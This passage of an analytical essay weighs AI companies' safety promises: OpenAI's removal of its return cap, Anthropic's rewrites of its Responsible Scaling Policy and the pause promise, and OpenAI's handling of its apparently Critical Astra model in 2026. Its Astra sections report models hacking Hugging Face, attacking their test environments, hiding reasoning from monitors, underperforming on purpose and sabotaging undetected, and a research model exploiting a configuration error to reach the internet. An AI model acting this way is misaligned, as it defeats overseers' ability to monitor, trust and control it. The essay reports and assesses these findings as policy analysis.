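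Musk also sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that he lost the $150 billion case in May 2026. The verdict was not a ruling that OpenAI gave the nonprofit a fair price for the cap.

### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

The OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that these holdings made it the largest charity in the United States.

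The OpenAI Foundation has spent very little of its holdings so far. EconoTimes puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.02% of its holdings. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* that the foundation approved another $1 billion over the following months and has paid out several hundred million. Taylor says it will initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI risks.

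Whether the stake is worth more than the cap depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI produces for all its owners, and *K* the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps. Under the cap, the nonprofit gets *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *K*. With a 26% stake, it gets 0.26*V*. The cap is better when

*V* − *K* > 0.26*V*, which means *V* > *K*/0.74

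If *K* is $1 trillion, the cap is better once *V* exceeds about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation gave up a claim that would pay out only if OpenAI was extremely successful, and received a stake that also has value if OpenAI is moderately successful. At the time of the change, the value of that stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. In this example, OpenAI would have to become 2.7 times as valuable before the cap was the better deal for the Foundation.

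The comparison also depends on how likely each valuation is. Suppose OpenAI will be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The cap and the stake are equally valuable on average if the chance of $10 trillion is about 4%. If the chance is 10%, the cap is worth $900 billion on average and the stake $494 billion.

The comparison leaves out a good deal:

- OpenAI has not published a total for *K*. If it were $300 billion, the cap would have been better above about $405 billion, less than the company's value at the time.
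- The 20% yearly rise would have favoured investors. If every capped claim rose at that rate, a *K* of $1 trillion would become $6.2 trillion after ten years, and the cap would be better only above $8.4 trillion.
- The Foundation's warrant, its right to further shares, improves the new deal in the most successful cases. If it raised the stake to 35%, the dividing line would move from $1.35 trillion to $1.54 trillion.
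- Selling new shares to raise money would dilute the stake. At 20%, the line would fall to $1.25 trillion.
- The example ignores timing and taxes, and assumes that OpenAI would be equally valuable under both arrangements.

### The arguments over removing it

Altman argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many companies might build it. More competition makes a $10 trillion OpenAI less likely. In the example, the nonprofit is better off with its stake than under the cap if that chance is below about 4%, so Altman's argument holds if his forecast is right.

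OpenAI also wanted investors' money, and investors in its two most recent funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if it failed to restructure by certain deadlines. Removing the cap could leave the nonprofit better off by helping the company grow. In the example, the nonprofit would have received $500 billion if OpenAI were worth $1.5 trillion with the cap. A 26% stake would be worth the same amount if removing the cap raised the company's value by 28%, to about $1.92 trillion.

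Taylor adds that the Foundation now has access to major resources "before AGI arrives". That is an advantage for anyone who thinks early spending on AI safety will do more good than a much larger sum after AGI. The Foundation's grants will have to become much larger for this advantage to matter.

Critics replied that investors would not have pressed so hard to remove a limit they never expected to reach. This is a serious objection because the nonprofit and the investors were dividing the same total. If Altman's forecast was right, investors gave the nonprofit a valuable stake to remove a cap that would probably never have affected them. They may have had other reasons, such as wanting a simpler company that could sell shares to the public. But OpenAI could have met that need with ordinary shares and a much higher limit, for instance by giving the nonprofit most of the value above $10 trillion.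 Investors who thought OpenAI was nearly certain never to be worth that much would have lost little by agreeing.

The warrant serves this purpose to a small extent by giving the Foundation more shares if OpenAI does well, but investors' returns still have no upper limit.

In an open letter, civil society leaders, former employees and Nobel laureates objected to the original plan on different grounds, arguing that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. OpenAI then kept the nonprofit in control, which resolves much of that objection if the Foundation's directors are willing to overrule the business. OpenAI said in May 2025 that the same people would at first sit on both boards, so they may not be willing.

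### Judging the two promises

Restated in the six parts of a checkable rule, both promises are clearer than most safety frameworks:

| Part | Windfall clause | OpenAI's return cap |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Profit above 0.1% of world output | An investor's returns reach the limit |
| Measurer | The company's accounts, with world output from a body such as the World Bank | OpenAI, from its payments to investors |
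| Required action | Pay a set share of the profit to a distributor | Send everything above the limit to the nonprofit |
| Deadline | Each year | None in OpenAI's public description |
| Exits | A suitable tax could replace it | OpenAI could restructure, if regulators did not object |
| Consequence of breach | The distributor can sue | Attorneys general can act to protect the charity |

The windfall clause has the better trigger because outsiders could calculate most payments from published accounts. Under OpenAI's cap, few people outside the company knew each investor's limit or could have checked how close anyone was to reaching it. On paper, the clause is also the milder promise, since it would take about 18% of a $12 trillion profit, whereas the cap could have given the nonprofit nearly everything above the investors' limits.

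A windfall clause and OpenAI's return cap would both become harder to keep as their triggers approached. OpenAI faced this problem early because investors cared about returns that were still years away and could withhold money if those returns were capped. It therefore had a strong reason to remove the cap long before it owed the nonprofit anything under it. A company with a windfall clause might face the same pressure as soon as investors took a trillion-dollar profit seriously.

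Windfall clauses and OpenAI's cap differ most in who would have to agree to a change. Changing a windfall clause would require the consent of its distributor, which could be an independent organisation with its own lawyers. OpenAI owed returns above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled it, so the people running the company also had a large say in what its main beneficiary would accept. The attorneys general were the only outsiders in the negotiation with both a duty to protect the nonprofit and the power to stop the deal. Without them, the nonprofit might have lost control of the company as well as the cap.

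OpenAI replaced the cap openly and gave the nonprofit something valuable in return, so it did not break the promise in the ordinary sense. But anyone who had relied on the cap to share out the wealth of an extremely successful OpenAI lost that protection before anyone knew whether the company would become that successful. A company that wants people to believe a similar promise should make it to someone it doesn't control and give them the right to refuse any change.

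## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI could not remove its return cap until two attorneys general had accepted the deal. Anthropic needed no such approval to remove its promise to pause, because it had made the promise to the public, in a policy its own board could amend.

### The wording, version by version

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

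The promise to pause appeared in large bold type on the second page. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the sentence. Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, delay releasing new ones, or both, if it became able to build models faster than it could meet the matching safety requirements. The promise therefore covered training as well as release.

The promise had one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". GovAI recounts the company's example, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. A rival that was merely careless or a few months ahead would not have fitted that description.

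The second version, of October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to a danger that already existed. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception still didn't cover a case in which Anthropic reached a threshold first, with no other developer close behind.

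In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a related commitment that attracted less attention. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. According to the changelog in its current policy, it made the change because thresholds do not fall naturally into such levels. It promised instead to review all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months later. Under the old rule, it would have had to define by then how to recognise a model that needed ASL-4.

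Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change in the new version. Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next 134 days. On December 2, its policy page still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version | In force from | Duty to pause | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor |
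| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Do not train or release a model without adequate safeguards | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on rivals | The scenario stops applying |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic notes that it may also pause in other cases | The same |

The addition in the last row does not oblige Anthropic to pause. In version 3.4, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two scenarios, but it could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

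### The safeguards of May 2025

The best evidence that the old policy constrained Anthropic is the set of ASL-3 safeguards that it activated in May 2025. Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for them seven months earlier, with four layers of protection against misuse:

- Access controls would match the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted research partner could get looser filters than the general public.
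- Classifiers would score every prompt and reply in real time. They would update the score while the model was still writing, which allows them to stop an answer partway through.
- A slower system would scan conversations with a cheap model and send suspicious ones to a more capable model.
- When someone found a new jailbreak, staff would patch it quickly and retrain the classifiers to recognise it.

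To prevent theft of the model weights, the plan required several people to authorise any access to them. Access would be temporary and require a hardware key. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

The company changed the security standard in the same month that it activated the safeguards. Version 2.2, dated May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Previously the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. The argument is reasonable, but a company that couldn't meet its original standard in time might have made the same change.

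Anthropic reports that it introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gives no figure. Classifiers use computing power on every conversation they screen, and any filter strict enough to stop a determined attacker will probably also block some requests from legitimate biologists. Anthropic kept its promise when it considered the costs reasonable, which is weak evidence about what it would do if it expected keeping the promise to ruin the company.

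Anthropic and Karnofsky both credit the policy with bringing about the safeguards, and some of the company's behaviour supports them. After the policy's first year, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short of the text, including finishing a round of tests three days late. A company that regarded the policy as publicity is unlikely to have kept track of a three-day delay. But Anthropic resolved the problem partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It had also failed to design one set of tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy required, and the policy's next version dropped the buffer.

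Other companies have since built similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable policies within months of its announcement. But the companies might have built the classifiers anyway, to avoid a scandal or satisfy worried staff. These explanations are hard to separate because the leading companies all adopted such policies at about the same time, leaving no similar company without one for comparison.

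Without the policy, Anthropic would probably still have built some filters, but later, and it would have put less effort into them. It never had to pause because its safeguards were ready when it needed them.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's plans for itself from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

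Its entry for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons recommends much more for the industry than Anthropic plans to do itself. The entry covers models that could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to create a weapon that might do far more damage than COVID-19 did. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most likely threats and brief policymakers. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even a well-resourced attacker would be unlikely to get this help or steal the model's weights. That would probably take security at about SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

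GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding requirements and could lower them if a rival didn't match them. It now starts with easier ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and it promised to maintain ASL-3. GovAI says it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its unilateral commitments.

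Two new documents are meant to replace some of the pressure that the pause promise created. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals, many with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it.

The early record is fairly good. By April 2, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had met two goals: launching a set of ambitious security projects, and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither sounds difficult. A third, harder goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027, and had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its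 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the standard and the date in advance. This suggests that a company with a public goal can do useful work without the threat of a pause, at least when it doesn't have to stop training a model to reach the goal.

The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic has to discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold, whether it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry, and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers can find them without comparing two long documents. It also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from misaligned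 models, which is interesting but can't replace a review by an outsider.

Anthropic has already strengthened the rules for these reports in one way and weakened them in another. Version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic no longer has to give a fully unredacted report to all employees with regular clearance, but only to 200 people. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

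### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to the policy keeps a limited duty to delay. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold. A model that could help design a new biological weapon would not trigger the duty unless it also crossed that threshold.

Anthropic must delay in two scenarios. Restated in six parts, they look like this:

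| Part | Anthropic has a clear lead | All close rivals are careful |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no rival soon will | It has "strong evidence" that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety |
| Measurer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Required action | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay them until its safeguards are at least as good as its rivals' |
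| Deadline | None stated | None stated |
| Exits | It no longer believes that it has a significant lead | None listed, but one careless rival is enough to remove the duty |
| Consequence of breach | None stated | None stated |

If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but does not promise to delay anything.

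The condition about a clear lead is hard to meet. If "clear evidence" means being 90% sure, and Anthropic has three rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of soon developing a highly capable model, the chance that none of them will is only 73%. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, even though each rival is probably well behind. For Anthropic to be 90% sure, each rival's chance would have to be about 3.5% or less.

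The duty also lasts only while Anthropic's lead is significant. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals keep working while it waits, the duty ends after four months. If the missing safety work takes ten months, Anthropic may then resume with six months of it left.

The next table compares the old and new duties for a highly capable model that lacks the required safeguards.

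| Situation | Second version | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
| Rivals are close and all of them are careful | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, or use the exception and lobby for regulation | No duty to delay |
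| Anthropic can't tell how close or careful its rivals are | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |

The last row may matter most, since companies keep their most advanced work secret. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

Under the keep-or-break test, Anthropic is fairly likely to keep its commitment to pause when it has a clear lead, because a company loses least by pausing when its rivals are far behind. But Anthropic also gives up less by making this commitment, since it excludes the situations in which the company would lose the most by pausing.

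In November 2026, Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that it did not say which models it meant or when it expected them. If they are imminent, the first half of the condition for a clear lead is satisfied. The second half almost certainly isn't, since Amodei describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. The scenario with careful rivals would require strong evidence about the safety of every close competitor, which nobody outside those companies appears to have. Anthropic therefore probably has no duty to delay at present, although it chose to delay a training run in November for reasons the next section covers.

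### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that AI risk is a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one careful company pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that it ignored this problem in its old policy, where it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did.

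The reasoning is sound, but the second version already had an exception for careless rivals. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it removed the promise because of a forecast. GovAI gives the best reason not to rely on the exception. To use it, Anthropic would have had to argue that its own model added little risk, which would have given it an incentive to underestimate that risk.

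Anthropic also argues that no company could build the hardest safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that says SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The report only partly supports this argument, because GovAI equates the old policy's next security standard, ASL-4, with SL4. A company could still be able to reach SL4 at great expense even if SL5 were impossible. Anthropic's stronger point is that this expense would be hard to bear if rivals didn't take on the same expense.

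Anthropic's thresholds had also proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be coordinating the response by the time its models reached the higher levels. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to satisfy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Anthropic deserves some credit for avoiding that less visible retreat.

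The last reason is the pressure Karnofsky describes not to declare a threshold met. Two of Anthropic's decisions are consistent with it. On February 10, 2026, under its old policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing a junior researcher. In November, when such a declaration required much less of the company, it declared a more demanding threshold met. Its models had improved a great deal between the two decisions, so the decisions alone are weak evidence of that pressure.

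### The critics' reply

Few of the critics Mowshowitz quotes think Anthropic should have kept the promise just because it had made it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agrees the company was right to abandon it. But he argues that Anthropic should never have published the policy, and that people who break promises should answer for doing so even when it is the right decision.

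Much of the anger comes from how Anthropic's staff had described the promise. When someone complained online that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He quoted the sentence in bold type and dismissed such criticism as lazy. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Some also told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

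Hubinger's comment is the stronger evidence because anyone can read it, while Habryka describes private conversations. Habryka also acknowledges that Karnofsky had always described a weaker kind of commitment. After the rewrite, Hubinger argued that he had said only where the policy's lines were, not that they would never move. That is a fair reading of his words, and the policy did allow for revisions. But someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know what it will do when the time comes, not what its current document requires.

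People acted on the promise as they understood it. Habryka argues that it made working at Anthropic socially acceptable, since it answered the objection that employees were joining a dangerous race. Mowshowitz adds that many people accepted the policy as a compromise under which Anthropic could keep building as long as it would stop when it couldn't do so safely. Anthropic had already benefited from this acceptance when it withdrew the promise, and it did not have to give those benefits back.

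Ruben Bloom, another critic, sees a pattern of abandoned commitments. He recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, a commitment the company later dropped. The evidence for that promise is mostly private, as Habryka concedes, so outsiders should give it less weight than the published policy.

The critics' other main objection is to the timing. Anthropic replaced the policy when its models were close to reaching the higher levels. When Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 on February 10, it warned that ruling out the junior-researcher threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold along with the promise to pause. However, it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The report covered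 part of what the old policy would have required in a safety case if the model had crossed the threshold, which makes it less likely that Anthropic changed the policy just to avoid writing one.

Mowshowitz accepts that withdrawing a promise early is more honest than quietly breaking it later, but he concludes that Anthropic's remaining commitments are only statements of intent. In a second post under the same title, he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Calling all the commitments statements of intent is too strong, since Anthropic has published the Risk Reports it promised, but the description fits the duty to delay, which Anthropic can interpret for itself. Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

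### GovAI's mixed verdict

Two researchers who analysed version 3.0 for GovAI disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have made it fall behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have rewarded it for playing down the risk from its own models. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something else. They prefer the last option because they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow.

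They still see a real loss. A company that broke a promise to pause by releasing a model would have faced intense scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. They don't expect the same reaction if Anthropic publishes a report that finds the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the change troubled them less than it troubled others.

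They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without adding anything in return. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. Amodei partly addressed that criticism by proposing legislation in November 2026, nine months after the company dropped the promise.

Their three options leave out a fourth, a smaller promise. Anthropic could have promised to stop for a fixed period, such as 60 days, whenever it couldn't show that a model was safe, and to publish its reasons before resuming. A short pause would have been a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended one and would still have served as a warning. GovAI's researchers suggest other modest additions, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for the goals in the roadmap.

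### What a promise is worth when the promiser can rewrite it

Anthropic changed its promise to pause before having to keep or break it. The keep-or-break test did not allow for this.

In one version of the earlier example, rivals are further behind and a pause costs the company $12 billion. Breaking its promise would cost $14.1 billion ($10 billion in safety, $4 billion in reputation and an expected penalty of $0.1 billion), so it pauses. Now suppose it can rewrite the promise a year earlier, with a candid explanation. It would still lose the $10 billion in safety, but it would lose only $1 billion in reputation and pay no penalty. The total of $11 billion is less than the cost of pausing, so it rewrites the promise. Whenever a pause would cost between $11 billion and $14.1 billion, this company rewrites a promise it would have kept if it had been unable to change it.

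GovAI and Mowshowitz both gave Anthropic credit for being open about rewriting its promise, and they were right to, because the alternative was a promise that misled people for longer. But openness also makes promises easier to rewrite. If companies learn that a frank explanation is enough, they can promise almost anything and withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep.

A better amendment procedure would help. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. The trust has to approve the outside reviewers of a Risk Report but can't veto a change to the policy. Anthropic could let the trust veto any change that weakens a safeguard. It could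 also wait 90 days before such a change takes effect, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

Until a company accepts limits of that kind, outsiders should judge each of its promises by how soon it is likely to apply and how well it is defined. Anthropic had specified ASL-3 in detail and could manage the burden of its safeguards, which it built and has kept. It had barely defined ASL-4, and it dropped the promise to pause before anyone had to find out how burdensome ASL-4 would be.

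## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise was tested. OpenAI still had a comparable promise in August 2026, when it found that its Astra model might have reached the capability level at which it was supposed to stop development. Astra is therefore the best test so far of a written pause rule. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or delayed training several times that year when no rule clearly required it. Those cases make it easier to estimate how much difference OpenAI's rule made.

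### Which rule applied

The rule comes from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI designed the framework to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it has either of two abilities:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
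- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The framework's table then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. All work would stop, but it could resume once OpenAI finished writing the standard. The main text instead allows work to continue only while the safeguards are good enough.

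Version 2 of the framework was almost certainly still in force in August 2026, although OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 7, repeats version 2's definition of the threshold almost word for word. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, so it had not yet finished the revision. Its September 1 and 3 posts about Astra's release don't mention a new version.

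### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that Astra might be Critical. It had not shown that the model was, but wrote that it "cannot rule out" the possibility because Astra had done so well in tests of coding and cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and said it was monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training.

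The later dates come from three more posts, all published by OpenAI in 2026: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview*. The posts often mention reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| August 7 | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that falls below its new security bar |
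| August 18 | It has paused RL on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned RL run and many Astra workloads are still on hold; it will revise the framework |
| August 28 | It restarts the large RL run |
| September 1 | It confirms that Astra is Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The whole episode took 27 days, and OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that it was Critical.

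OpenAI writes that it began the two-week pause in this training after its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Astra was not involved in that attack. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came in July, so it had probably begun before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Astra's test results led directly to a narrower restriction, the pause on Astra work that fell below the new security bar.

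### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it) that it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". If a task uses 100 units of computing power and monitoring adds 20, monitoring uses one sixth of the total. OpenAI also monitors only some tasks. If those tasks use 30% of its computing power, monitoring them takes another 6%.

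That is still a large expense for a company short of chips. OpenAI won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The cost also rises with sales, because OpenAI monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools, such as a web browser. A company that cared only about appearances could have chosen something cheaper. However, OpenAI had recently had to explain an attack by its own models, so it also had selfish reasons to pay for monitoring.

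The internal monitoring includes a small pause rule that is better written than the framework's because it sets a clear deadline and requires caution when the evidence is unclear. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Only OpenAI can see whether its staff follow the rule, though outside assessors might be able to check the logs.

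### The rule and the conduct, step by step

| What version 2 called for | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a promise) | Announced a revision on August 18 and released Astra 16 days later, without mentioning a new version | Apparently missed |
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and monitoring by August 7 | Met |
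| Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Paused the work below its new security bar and continued the rest | Disputed |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Required Astra work to meet stricter controls before continuing | Met, in OpenAI's judgement |
| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Declared them sufficient on September 1 | Met, in OpenAI's judgement |

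OpenAI could reasonably have waited longer before acting. The framework requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it doesn't clearly require a halt while a model's level is uncertain. OpenAI still tightened its controls 25 days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It applied the cautious burden of proof that Anthropic had removed from its own policy six months earlier.

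The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

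But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over the written reasoning that the monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results mostly come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but they weaken one of the layers of protection it was relying on, and no outsider had to agree that the remaining layers were enough.

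### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

One reading is that OpenAI honoured the rule, since it tested a model against its threshold, found worrying results and slowed down at a commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework, and suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing its own model over cyber risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* also describes the framework as working, though it questions whether the pause would last under commercial pressure.

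The other reading is that OpenAI replaced the promised halt with a partial pause. Its posts don't describe any period when all Astra development stopped. On August 18 it wrote that "some Astra training and evaluations" met its new requirements, while many other workloads remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions, "but neither is stopping".

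Whether the partial pause broke the rule depends on when the duty to halt began and ended, which the framework leaves unclear.

| Interpretation | Halt begins | Halt ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI must halt only after confirming that a model is Critical, and had specified the safeguards by then | Never | Never | 0 days |
| It must halt once it can't rule out Critical, but its new controls of August 7 counted as the standard | August 7 | August 7 | 0 days |
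| It must halt once it can't rule out Critical, and specified the standard only when it described the controls in detail | August 7 | August 18 | 11 days |
| It must halt once it can't rule out Critical, until it judges the safeguards sufficient for release | August 7 | September 1 | 25 days |

The 11-day interpretation has some support in OpenAI's account. On August 18, the company wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face attack, so it was probably still writing parts of the standard while some work on Astra continued. OpenAI didn't say in either of its August posts that the new controls amounted to the Critical standard. But an outsider who accused OpenAI of a breach would have to disprove the interpretations that require no halt, which can't be done from the text.

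A partial pause can also be the better policy. OpenAI needed to keep running Astra to find out whether it was Critical, and it moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments before other work. A complete halt would have delayed both. The rule could easily have exempted tests and safety research from the halt, and OpenAI had 16 months to add that exemption before it needed one.

The partial-pause reading describes OpenAI's conduct more accurately. OpenAI added safeguards before release and restricted the riskiest work in the meantime, which accomplished much of what the framework was meant to do. But it never carried out the most demanding part of its promise, to "halt further development."

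OpenAI was also revising the framework while it decided what to do with Astra. On August 18, it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". When it cleared Astra for release two weeks later, it still cited the existing framework's test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk". OpenAI may have been right both times, because a framework can be adequate for one model but not for its successors. Still, the first Critical model reached the public before OpenAI had published a framework it considered adequate for such models.

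### The September pause

OpenAI paused again 17 days after releasing Astra. On September 20, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

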